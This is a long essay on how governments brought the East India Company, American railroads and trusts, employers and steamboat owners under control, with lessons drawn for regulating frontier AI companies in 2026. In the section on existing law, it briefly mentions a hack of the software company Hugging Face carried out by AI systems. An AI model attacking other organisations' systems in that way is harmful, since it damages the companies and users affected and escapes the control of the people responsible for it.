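The wording of the law shows the same caution. The bill in Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act*, a text that includes amendments, refers to "frauds", "Oppressions" and the "Scandal and Dishonour of this Nation". The act printed in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations* contains none of this language and mentions only "abuses" that had injured public credit and the company's commercial interests. The act also leaves open who owned Bengal, and arranges the province's government for as long as the territory remains "in the possession" of the company.

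The Regulating Act of 1773 put Bengal under a governor-general and four counsellors, who also supervised the company's other settlements. Parliament named the first five men, and for five years only the king could remove them, at the directors' request. The directors also had to show ministers the letters they received from India about taxes, war and government, but ministers had no power over the replies. The company kept its trade, territory and revenue.

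This proved to be the act's main weakness. In 1782 the Commons called on the directors to remove the governor-general, Warren Hastings, for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, arguing that it would be wrong to dismiss him during a war. Parliament could not overrule them without passing another law.

### Fox's bill and Pitt's act

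Charles James Fox, who led a coalition government with North, introduced such a bill in November 1783. It would have replaced the directors with seven commissioners, who would have governed India and made every appointment there. Parliament would have chosen them for four years, and the bill named Fox's political allies. The directors protested that Parliament was seizing their property. Fox's opponents said he would hand out jobs in India to secure a permanent majority. The bill passed the Commons by about two to one, but George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as his enemy. The Lords rejected it in December, and the king dismissed the government.

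The company also had friends in Parliament. Reports of Dalrymple's essay differ on how many MPs had a financial interest in the company. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* says about 40 percent owned shares but gives no date, while NDTV says that by the 1770s about a quarter either owned shares or drew company pay. Men who had made fortunes in India, known as "nabobs", came home and bought seats. But their money also made enemies for the company. Talking Points Memo, an American politics site, compares the nabobs to today's technology billionaires and says the old nobility, who held most of their wealth in land, feared people with so much cash.

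William Pitt, the next prime minister, succeeded in 1784 with an India Act that left the directors most of what they cared about. They kept the trade and went on choosing almost all officials, although the king could recall any of them. The act also created a Board of Control, six senior politicians who could read the company's papers on government, rewrite the directors' orders to India and require them to send the new version. Ministers therefore gained the final say over policy without gaining control of appointments, which answered the main objection to Fox's bill. When the directors refused in 1788 to pay for four regiments that the board wanted to send, Parliament passed another act confirming that they had to pay.

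The board controlled the directors much better than it controlled events in India. Pitt's act forbade the company to pursue "schemes of conquest", but the company fought Mysore again in 1789–92 and 1798–99 and kept expanding. Orders still took months to arrive, and ministers did not always want to stop a governor who was winning wars.

Edmund Burke, an MP who had once defended the company's charter, persuaded the Commons to impeach Hastings, one of the company's governors. The trial in the House of Lords lasted from 1788 to 1795. Hastings had claimed that his authority over the city of Benares came from Mughal custom and not from any British act. Burke answered that the company had received its power in trust, and that no legitimate government could delegate absolute power to anyone. The Lords acquitted Hastings, as Burke had expected given the company's connections, but the trial forced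 the company's defenders to argue in public about who was entitled to judge the company.

### Losing the trade, then the territory

From 1793 Parliament renewed the company's charter every twenty years, which gave MPs a regular chance to change the terms without waiting for a bankruptcy or a scandal. By 1813 merchants outside London wanted access to the company's markets, especially because Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British goods. Parliament opened the India trade to them, let the company keep its monopoly on trade with China, and required it to keep separate accounts for commerce and government.

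In 1833 Parliament ended the company's China monopoly and made it give up trade altogether, leaving it only to govern India for the next twenty years. Manchester and other industrial towns now had their own MPs, and their manufacturers wanted open markets. The change also removed a conflict of interest, because a company that both taxed weavers and bought their cloth could use its officials to keep the price down. Parliament compensated the shareholders with a dividend of 10.5 percent a year, paid from Indian taxes. When the charter came up for renewal in 1853, Parliament set no new term and opened the company's civil service to competitive examination, so the directors lost control of their most valuable appointments.

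In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's army mutinied, and the rebellion spread across northern India. In 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories, army and administration to the Crown, under a Secretary of State for India. The company petitioned against this but had little left to bargain with, because it no longer traded, it could not send an order that ministers opposed, and its shareholders would get their dividends whoever governed. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the 1858 act dissolved the company, but it survived until 1874, with almost nothing to do except pay those dividends.

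These acts gave Indians no control over their own government. They moved power from the company's directors in London to ministers there, who answered to a Parliament that nobody in India had elected. Indian taxpayers paid the shareholders' dividends and the cost of putting down the rebellion. Britain did not commit itself to responsible government in India until 1917, and India became independent in 1947. The company's critics in Britain had often cared about Indians' suffering, but their demand was that the company answer to Parliament.

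### The comparison with AI companies

In his *New York Times* essay, Dalrymple draws the lesson that "states can master corporations". According to Common Dreams, he thinks governments still have the means to dismantle entrenched corporate power and lack only the courage to use them. He accepts that AI companies have no armies, but he sees them moving into the US Army. In June 2025 it made executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit, and he says this puts the executives ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts in one way. This seems wrong, because reserve officers take orders from the army and so don't have the power Clive had when he commanded one.

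Political courage also explains little of the earlier history. Fox had courage but lost his office. North avoided the largest question, and he got the first controls through because the company was nearly bankrupt. The later acts depended on expiring charters and a rebellion.

Chesterman, a scholar of international law, is more cautious. He grants that today's technology companies may lack the East India Company's economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. (His figure for the company's share of global trade, half, looks far too high. A book review from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says it was half of Britain's trade.) He can imagine a repeat of 1858 if AI became so essential to security or the economy that ordinary oversight was not enough. For now, he says, governments are afraid of holding back innovation or falling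 behind their rivals.

AI companies resemble the East India Company in having something that states need. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that officials have already put text written by a language model into a British act of Parliament, and that ministers' briefings and speeches pass through models built in the United States and China. In Ehrlich and Venkat's *CASI Deep Dive*, the historian Joshua Ehrlich says that technology firms, like the East India Company, have committed themselves to the cause of knowledge and moved into science and education, which people had long regarded as the business of states.

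A government can depend on a company's technology without the company deciding how it is used. *Merchants of Power* (Reed and Sage-Passant, 2026) describes two episodes in Ukraine's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused to extend coverage to occupied Sevastopol for a drone attack because he considered the attack an escalation. In October 2026 the terminals on Ukrainian drones suddenly slowed after Ukraine refused an American demand to stop striking Russian oil refineries. Musk said the US government was paying for the service and set the terms of use. If he is right, Washington had gained the kind of control over Starlink that the Board of Control had over the East India Company's orders. Ukraine, whose soldiers depended on the service, had no control over it in either case.

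Parliament's greatest advantage was that the company's exclusive rights came from the state and ran out on a known date. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are ordinary corporations with no such charter. Their right to do business does not expire, and they can raise money from private investors. A government that wanted similar leverage would have to create it, for instance by requiring developers to renew a licence, or use the things developers already need from it, such as contracts, electricity connections and permission to export.

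The earlier acts are a better guide to what such a licence might require. Parliament gained access to the company's papers in 1773 and power over its orders in 1784. An AI regulator with only the access ministers had in 1773 would see a developer's test results after the developer had acted. To have the powers of 1784, it would need to see plans for training and using a model in time to change them.

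### Public shares, vetoes and public computing

A golden share gives a government a veto over certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. In 2025 the US government took one in U.S. Steel when it allowed a Japanese company to buy the firm. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want governments to hold golden shares in AI companies and use the veto when public safety is threatened. This resembles the Board of Control, since ministers would have power over policy and leave the business to its managers. But the board also read the East India Company's correspondence and could write its own orders. A veto over a model's release would not address dangers that arose while the company was still training the model or using it internally.

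Other proposals would give the public part-ownership of AI developers. Kim mentions non-voting shares that would distribute AI profits to citizens, and *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) describes US senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public stake of up to 50 percent. Non-voting shares would provide money without control, while a large voting stake could provide both but also create a conflict of interest. Parliament took £400,000 a year from the company after 1767, and in 1773 North was unwilling to change its monopoly because Britain relied on it to bring in money from Bengal. A government that relied partly on AI dividends would have a similar reason to avoid restricting a profitable developer.

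Kim's own model is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). During the First World War the US government started building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Congress never completed the deal, and in 1933 it created the TVA, a public corporation that took over the dam, built others and sold cheap electricity. Its supporters also wanted a standard for judging what private power companies charged.

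A TVA for AI would own data centres and power supplies, and perhaps models for defence, codebreaking and fusion research. Government departments and universities would depend less on private suppliers, and officials would learn first-hand what these systems cost and what they can do. But it would operate alongside the frontier developers without giving the state any power over them. The dam at Muscle Shoals still produces electricity after a hundred years, but the best AI chips fall behind within a few, so Congress would have to keep spending heavily on new ones.

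Public owners can be careless too. In 2008 a dyke broke at one of the TVA's coal plants and buried part of the surrounding countryside in ash. The more serious objection to state ownership of AI is that ministers could misuse the power it gave them. Fox's opponents had no great love for the company, but they feared what a minister would do with its patronage. A government that owned the leading AI developers would control systems far more useful to it than a supply of jobs in Bengal, perhaps including some that could help it stay in office. Pitt responded to the fear about patronage by dividing the powers. A modern version might give one body the veto and another the job of inspecting models, and let neither direct how the systems are used.

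Most countries have no frontier AI developer that they could own or whose decisions they could veto. Britain has set up a Sovereign AI Fund to invest in AI companies, but Darling found that more than a third of the companies it had backed were American-owned and that it had attached no conditions to its investments. North could attach conditions to his loan because the East India Company was close to bankruptcy and had nowhere else to borrow. A fund that competes with private investors to back promising companies has much less power to set conditions.

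## Why control of railroads and trusts moved from courts to agencies

American railroads after the Civil War rarely had to answer to Congress, whereas the East India Company had to go back to Parliament whenever its charter was about to run out. If a locomotive set fire to a barn, or a railroad charged one farmer more than his neighbour, the victim could usually do nothing but sue. Between 1887 and 1914 Congress moved part of the handling of such disputes from the courts to *regulatory agencies*, specialised public bodies that write and enforce rules for an industry.

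### Courts before the agencies

Tort law, which decides who must pay for harm, developed largely around railroad accidents, in which locomotives killed livestock, burned crops and hit wagons at crossings. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* that courts coped well enough while most Americans farmed and most firms were small. In 1832 a large but incomplete survey found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000, but by 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million each. Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard, noted in 1888 that one fairly modest Boston railroad employed three times as many people as the Massachusetts state government. By 1900 industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 people a year and injuring two million.

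Anyone who sued a company of this size faced better lawyers and years of delay. The company might also have helped choose the judge, because party machines controlled many judicial appointments and industrialists influenced the machines. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each had judges who issued orders against the other, and Gould won by paying larger bribes to more New York legislators. Critics accused Standard Oil of intimidating witnesses and destroying evidence. Much of this evidence comes from campaigning journalists, who wrote about the worst cases, so it shows that rich litigants could buy judges but not how often they did.

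Judges could also favour companies without taking a bribe. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), New York's highest court held that a railroad that started a fire had to pay only for the house next to it, not for the others the fire reached. The judges said that no private fortune could cover the rest of the damage.

Glaeser and Shleifer use *subversion* for every way of escaping a legal penalty, including bribery, political pressure, delay and superior legal resources. They say their argument doesn't depend on which method is used. The choice of remedy does depend on the method, because moving disputes to an agency achieves little if unsympathetic judges can overrule it.

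### A commission that could not set rates

Even an honest court would have struggled to control railroad rates. It could find that a railroad had overcharged a farmer last year, but the farmer also needed to know what he would pay next year. Many shippers lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Several states set up railroad commissions, but in 1886 the Supreme Court barred states from regulating rates on journeys that crossed state lines.

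Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. It required railroads to publish their rates and keep them "reasonable and just", and it restricted charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. The act also created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to hear complaints. The commission could declare a rate unreasonable, but if the railroad ignored its order, it had to go to court to enforce it.

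The act did not say whether the commission could also decide what the railroad should charge instead, but the commission assumed that it could. In 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress had given the commission no power to prescribe rates, "either maximum or minimum or absolute". The commission also could not set rates indirectly, by finding what rate would have been reasonable in the past and asking a court to impose it in future. The Court repeated this some months later in *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co*. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that the commission no longer had authority "to do anything of an effective character". According to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, which covers both cases, the commission won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906.

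The act of 1887 had not granted the power in question, so these rulings can be explained without bribery. Congress had created an agency but left the courts in charge of it.

The Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolise a market. It created no agency to enforce these bans, leaving the government and injured competitors to sue. Since the ICC already supervised railroads, it was unclear whether the new law covered them. *The Trans-Missouri Case* (Landry and Stone) examines the lawsuit that settled this question, over a group of western railroads that fixed their rates together. In March 1897 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act applied to them. Within a few months, the Court had barred railroads from setting rates jointly and had also barred the ICC from setting rates for them.

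By 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt was pressing Congress to give the commission the power it lacked to set rates. Hines (1905), a railroad lawyer, asked in a pamphlet whether Congress could instead let a court that condemned a rate decide the lawful one and enforce it. This would have filled the gap in the law and kept judges in control. Congress chose the commission, and the Hepburn Act of 1906 let it set maximum rates, inspect railroads' accounts and require uniform bookkeeping. The commission's orders now took effect unless a court suspended them. Before 1906 a railroad that disobeyed an order could keep charging its old rate until the case ended, which gave it a reason to prolong the case.

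Antitrust law followed a similar course. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil but said that the Sherman Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade, which left judges to decide which restraints were unreasonable. Many reformers thought this gave judges too much discretion, and many businessmen wanted to know in advance what was legal. In 1914 the Clayton Act restricted particular practices, and Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate companies and order them to stop "unfair methods of competition". Courts could still review the FTC's orders.

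### Large rare penalties and small regular ones

Glaeser and Shleifer explain the move to agencies with a model of a firm that can pay to escape a penalty. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 million of damage, and a $5,000 precaution would remove the risk. If an accident happens, the firm can pay $200,000 to escape the judgment.

| Enforcement | Expected cost of skipping the precaution | What the firm does |
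|---|---|---|
| Honest court awards $1 million | $10,000 | Takes the precaution |
| Firm can escape the award for $200,000 | $2,000 | Skips it |
| Inspector always imposes a $6,000 fine, which costs more than $6,000 to evade | $6,000 | Takes the precaution |

Raising the damages to $10 million would change nothing in the second case, since the firm would still spend $200,000 and pay none of them. In general, the firm takes the precaution only if

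chance of a penalty × the smaller of the penalty and the cost of escaping it

comes to more than the precaution costs. A court has to wait for an accident, so the chance is 1 percent and the firm would need to face a loss of at least $500,000. An inspector can look for the missing precaution at any time. For a $6,000 fine to work he must catch at least 83 percent of offenders, but he could catch far fewer if the fine were larger. With a fine just below $200,000, catching slightly more than one in forty would do. In this version of the argument, the inspector may be no more honest than the judge. His advantage is that he can punish often enough to keep each penalty small.

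Regulation makes some firms take a precaution that gains them nothing, because the inspector cannot tell which firms those are. In the example, requiring every firm to spend $5,000 is better than doing nothing only if the precaution works for more than half of them. An honest court that charges firms for the accidents they cause lets each firm decide for itself whether the precaution is worth taking. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore prefer courts wherever firms cannot subvert them.

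Glaeser and Shleifer think American courts failed because companies grew. A company ten times larger does ten times the damage and spends ten times as much on precautions, but they assume that influencing a judge costs it no more, so it has more to gain from doing so. *Strict liability*, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes, should fail first. Because a careful firm still pays when it is unlucky, damages have to be higher to make care worthwhile, and higher damages give firms more reason to influence the judge. *Negligence*, under which only careless firms pay, should last somewhat longer, and regulation longer still. Glaeser and Shleifer note that negligence did replace strict liability in the 1870s and that agencies came afterwards.

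The model explains the timing of these changes less well than their order, because many companies had become very large years or decades before Congress acted. Glaeser and Shleifer attribute the delay to politics. They argue that until late in the century, railroads and employers had harmed too few voters, and Civil War loyalties still decided elections. Cheap national magazines then spread news of the scandals, and Roosevelt campaigned on them. This is plausible, but it means that the model is better at explaining which reforms people wanted than why they passed when they did.

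Glaeser and Shleifer are also inconsistent about when a firm pays for influence. They write that it invests before any accident happens, but their results depend on it paying only when it faces a penalty. If the firm in the example had to spend the $200,000 in advance, it would take the $5,000 precaution instead, and the courts would work. But a railroad with more than forty such risks would buy the influence, because the precautions would cost more. If that influence worked on inspectors as well as judges, neither small fines nor large court awards would deter the railroad. Agencies should therefore do best against methods that a company pays for case by case, such as bribing a witness or prolonging an appeal. Against a company that helps choose the officials, an agency is better only if its staff are harder to influence than judges. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest they might be, partly because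 regulators specialise and are rewarded for finding violations.

### What very weak states should do

If the firm could escape any penalty with a bribe of less than $5,000, no fine or court award would make it take the precaution. Passing a law would then lead to bribery without improving safety. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very weak states should not legislate against such harms.

One example is Russia, which set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. The commission could not stand up to large enterprises, so it made lists of small ones, such as bakeries, that might abuse their position in a local market. Owners often had to pay bribes to get off the lists. Poland and the Czech Republic, which were stronger states, show the middle case. Poland copied American securities law and created an independent commission to enforce it, and its stock market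 grew quickly. The Czech government relied on courts, and fraud helped to ruin its market. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but these two had similar incomes and made the choice at about the same time.

The advice to do nothing is drastic, and it assumes that a weak state will stay weak. Glaeser and Shleifer admit that laws can make officials harder to corrupt, as American civil service reform did by reducing the power of party machines. They also suggest that strong states return to courts, and cite the deregulation of American airlines, trucking and finance since the 1970s. This evidence is poor, because Congress mostly replaced control of airline fares with competition between airlines, not lawsuits.

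*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, an article written partly in reply to Shleifer, argues that neither courts nor regulators are better in general, because companies can subvert both. It argues that the outcome depends on how a particular court or agency works and whether it has rivals. The ICC's history supports this, since the same commission had almost no power in 1900 and a great deal ten years later.

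### Compensation for injured workers

A worker who sued his employer over an accident before about 1911 had to prove that the employer had been careless. Even then, he could lose if he had known the risks when he took the job, if another worker had caused the accident, or if he had been careless himself. Witnesses often worked for the same employer and feared losing their jobs. In *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) collected surveys of families who had lost their main earner in an industrial accident. On average, about 43 percent of the families received nothing. The average payment, including families who received nothing, was 56 percent of one year's earnings.

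These figures do not show that employers were corrupting the courts. In the studies of accident causes that Fishback and Kantor compare, employers were to blame in between 0.2 and 47.8 percent of cases. Even if judges had applied the law exactly, more than half of the families might have received nothing. The rule itself excluded many people, and others accepted small settlements because lawsuits were expensive and slow.

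*Framing the Issues* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes the case of Jim Hurd, who died in 1916 when slate fell from the roof of a Virginia coal mine. The company's lawyers thought a court would probably find the company negligent. Hurd's brother asked for $8,000, and after long negotiations the family got $2,500. Three years later Virginia had a workers' compensation law, which required employers to pay no matter who was at fault. Under it the family would have received $100 for the funeral and half of Hurd's wages, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks. That is at most $3,100 over nearly six years, not much more than the settlement. Families with weaker cases gained the most, since the company had been paying them one or two hundred dollars or nothing.

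Forty-three states passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that a New Jersey family on an average wage could now expect payments worth about two and a half years' income. By 1915, 2.9 percent of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4 percent in Connecticut got nothing. Both states had set up offices to make sure employers paid, and families received almost exactly what the law promised. Fishback and Kantor suspect that the laws worked less well in states that left disputes to the courts.

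Many employers supported the change even though it meant paying accident victims one and a half to three times as much as before. The old system was becoming riskier for them because state legislatures had been removing the three defences and juries were making larger awards. Only 25 to 40 percent of what employers spent on liability insurance reached injured workers. The new payments were predictable, and employers recovered much of the cost by paying lower wages, at least where workers had no union.

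Workers accepted this because most of them had no good way to insure themselves. Insurers charged individuals high prices for accident cover, if they offered it at all, so families had to keep savings in case of an injury. Once the laws passed, families saved less and could spend more. Insurers expected to sell more policies, so they supported the laws as long as the state did not take over the insurance business.

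Reformers had also hoped the laws would reduce accidents. Fatal accidents became less common in manufacturing but more common in coal mining, perhaps because coal companies found accidents harder to prevent. Records of non-fatal accidents from before and after the laws are hard to compare, because the laws gave workers a reason to report them. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Appendixes*, report that states recorded two to ten times as many serious non-fatal accidents after the laws began.

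Workers' compensation fits part of Glaeser and Shleifer's argument. It replaced large, uncertain awards with smaller, nearly certain ones, which gave employers less reason to fight each claim. But compensation laws passed because the main groups all expected to gain, whereas railroads had to be forced to accept the Hepburn Act.

### Who regulation serves

Once an agency exists, the companies it regulates have good reason to try to influence it. A trucking company may gain or lose millions from one decision, so it hires lobbyists, while a shopper may lose a few cents on each purchase and will probably never hear of the decision. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, which is known as *regulatory capture*. In an earlier study with Claire Friedland, he had found no evidence that regulating electricity companies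 lowered prices.

The historian Gabriel Kolko had already made a similar case about the ICC in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), arguing that many railroad managers wanted federal regulation because they could not stop undercutting one another. His argument has some support, since railroads favoured the Elkins Act of 1903, which banned the secret discounts that large customers such as Standard Oil had forced them to give. But most railroads fought the Hepburn Act, which let the commission lower their rates.

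The commission's later history is better evidence for capture. From 1935 it also regulated trucking, and it limited competition so strictly that truckers and their unionised drivers became its main beneficiaries. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the economist Sam Peltzman recalls working in 1971 on a White House plan to change this. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the group to drop it because nearly every House member had truckers and a union branch in his district. Ford revived the plan as president four years later, when inflation had made lower prices politically valuable and railroad bankruptcies were costing Congress billions. Within a few years Congress had passed all of it.

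Peltzman thinks that Stigler's theory explains what happens to agencies better than it explains why they appear. Industries have often resisted new regulation, including most of the consumer laws of the early twentieth century. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in the same collection, points out that drug companies spent heavily to fight the laws of 1938 and 1962, although they made it harder for new rivals to enter the market. He also describes a second form of capture, in which an industry persuades an agency to stop enforcing its rules. Shleifer replies that much bad regulation has other causes, such as ignorance, ideology and officials who worry about the wrong mistakes. For example, a drug regulator gets the blame for a few deaths from a vaccine it approved, but not for many deaths caused by its delay in approving one.

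These replies are convincing about how agencies begin, but less so about what an agency will be like after thirty years. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that in many cases regulators are so easy to capture that having none would be better. The act of 1906 did protect the railroads' customers, but the commission changed, and as a result their grandchildren paid too much for freight.

### Letting the AI industry regulate itself

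Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about whether AI companies should have an outside regulator. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator would be a mistake.

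An essay in City Journal, a conservative magazine, argues for self-regulation, in which Congress could give an industry body the power to enforce its own standards. It argues that only people in the industry understand the technology well enough to write the rules, and that statutory definitions go out of date before Congress can change them. It also cites the history of regulation, saying Congress took fifty years after the Wright brothers to create the Federal Aviation Administration. But the government had been licensing pilots and aircraft since 1926. The essay also recommends self-regulation to executives as almost a "get-out-of-jail-free card", which is unlikely to reassure people who want the rules to bind those executives.

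Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that FINRA is not really a case of an industry governing itself, because it enforces laws that Congress passed, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Even with this oversight, the finance watchdog Better Markets, which they cite, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI version without a public agency supervising it would be weaker.

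FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so no single firm pays for much of its budget, and honest brokers gain when it expels a crooked one. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each would make up a large part of an industry body's membership. Such a body could still do useful work, because its staff would know what to look for and could check often. But a company that disliked a finding could threaten to leave, unless the law required it to belong.

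On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so in Glaeser and Shleifer's terms the penalty for breaking it is zero, and a company has no need to subvert enforcement. It may still have some indirect force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise about safety might count as deception. But the FTC would have to want to bring the case.

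### Existing law and breaking companies up

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, wrote in response to the White House event that existing laws already apply to AI companies. Anyone harmed by a defective product can sue, states can prosecute deceptive business practices, and courts can hold executives personally responsible. She wants prosecutors to use these powers now, starting with the July hack of the software company Hugging Face by AI systems. She compares the industry's promises to those of Meta, which set up its own oversight from around 2018 while, according to evidence in later jury trials, concealing harm to children.

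Lawsuits may work quite well against harms that happen often. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to thousands of people, some of them will sue, and the company will learn how much that advice costs it in damages. Lawsuits are much weaker at deterring rare disasters. The company could spend years appealing, and if the damage exceeded everything it owned, the victims could not collect the rest. Khan also says that American courts go easy on corporate lawbreaking, which is a reason not to depend on them. She asks Congress to supplement existing law with mandatory testing, independent supervision and the power to break up the largest AI companies.

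Breaking up companies was also a Progressive Era remedy. Woodrow Wilson campaigned in 1912 for smaller firms instead of regulated monopolies, and Glaeser and Shleifer's model gives him some support. Suppose the company in the example were split into three equal ones, each with a third of the damage and a third of the precaution cost. Each would pay $1,667 for the precaution. Escaping a judgment would still cost each company $200,000, or $2,000 on average, so all three would now take the cheaper option, the precaution.

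Breaking up a company works because smaller companies do less damage, but that may not be true of AI developers. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be as dangerous in the hands of a small developer as a large one, and testing it would cost about the same. The developers created by a breakup might also take more risks to stay ahead of one another.

The case for separating the layers of the AI business is stronger. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, identifies four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Three companies dominate cloud computing, and one, Nvidia, had 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips when the article appeared. A cloud company that also owns models can favour its own models over its customers'. Antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time, so the article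 recommends rules set in advance, including bans on one company owning two layers and duties to treat all customers alike.

The Hepburn Act contained such a rule, which forbade railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that a railroad with coal mines could not favour its own coal. The Supreme Court soon read the rule narrowly, and railroads kept their interest in the mines by putting them into separate companies. A modern law would need to cover partnerships and large investments as well as outright ownership, because cloud companies have used all three to tie themselves to AI developers.

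### A new agency for AI

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests, protect personal data and promote competition. They argue that the government has stretched old laws to cover new technology for decades, and that each improvised fix makes the next one harder. They call the result "regulatory debt". In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after private negotiations. The episode shows that the government can act quickly, but also that a company may have only a conversation with officials to guide it, and that the public may never find out what either side agreed to.

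Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, also called for a new agency at a conference in February, as *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports. But when Ramzanali and Lenhart published their article on December 2, 2026, no such agency existed. States had acted before Congress, passing laws on reporting and auditing. The newest federal proposal was a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, testing and incident reports, let companies pay the people who evaluate their models, and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

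The railroad commission's first nineteen years show how such an agency could disappoint. Congress would have to state explicitly that the agency may set requirements and stop a release, since judges have recently become less willing to let agencies interpret their own powers. The agency's orders should apply while a company appeals, as the ICC's did after 1906. Otherwise a developer could release a model and spend a year in court, and by then it would have replaced the model with a newer one.

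Capture may be harder to prevent, because AI companies can pay far more than a government and will want to hire anyone who learns to test models at an agency. The public is paying attention in 2026, but its interest may fade, as its interest in railroads did after 1906. Splitting the work between bodies might help, and so might publishing test results so that outsiders can see when an agency has stopped enforcing its rules.

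An AI agency would also have to know what to require. A factory inspector can see whether a machine has a guard, and everyone understands how the guard prevents injuries. In the example, regulation was worthwhile only if the precaution worked for more than half of the firms required to take it. Nobody can yet say that with confidence about most safety measures for advanced AI. An agency could start with requirements that are easy to check, such as running a test before using a model and reporting the result truthfully. It could then impose small, regular penalties for violations, but the requirements would make people safer only if the test could detect the danger.

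## Why early safety laws failed and had to be rewritten

From 1838, the first federal safety inspectors in the United States examined steamboat boilers by eye and wrote down an opinion, for which the owner paid them five dollars. They had no test that could detect a dangerous boiler. Boilers kept exploding, and Congress rewrote the law in 1852 and again in 1871, changing who chose the inspectors, who paid them and what they had to check.

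### Steamboats before 1838

A steamboat on the Mississippi or the Ohio carried up to seven long iron boilers, fed by a pump that ran off the main drive shaft. When the boat stopped for passengers, the pump stopped too, but the fires kept burning. The water level fell, the exposed iron overheated, and the boiler could burst at the dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) says that rivermen knew low water was dangerous but didn't know why. Some engineers had trained for only three months. The paper quotes an estimate of about 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848.

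Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and five other western states followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws had almost no effect because they could cover only journeys within one state. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed some 60 people. Congress considered federal inspections but passed nothing. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, but few people on the rivers read their report.

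On April 25, 1838, the steamboat *Moselle*, holder of the speed record from Cincinnati to St. Louis, had just left the dock when all four of its boilers exploded. About 150 of the 260 to 280 people on board died or disappeared. Congress passed the first federal safety regulation within eleven weeks.

### Inspectors who lived on fees

Under the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, a boat's owner applied to the local federal judge, who appointed one or more "skilled and competent" inspectors. They examined the hull once a year and the boilers every six months, and certified whether they thought the boilers "sound and fit for use". The act did not define a sound boiler. The owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection, and faced a $500 penalty for running without a licence.

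Langlois and colleagues report that these fees were the inspectors' only income and that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. An inspector who condemned a boiler was turning away his own customer, and no supervisor checked his work. Even an honest inspector could do little, because nobody can tell by looking whether a boiler will hold under pressure. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law student's article on early safety laws, adds that the act barred anyone with a financial interest in making steam engines from serving as an inspector. This excluded many of the people who understood the engines, and judges were poorly equipped to choose inspectors from the rest.

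Besides inspectors, Congress had relied on criminal penalties and lawsuits. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. That rule strongly favoured victims, but few sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

### The act of 1852

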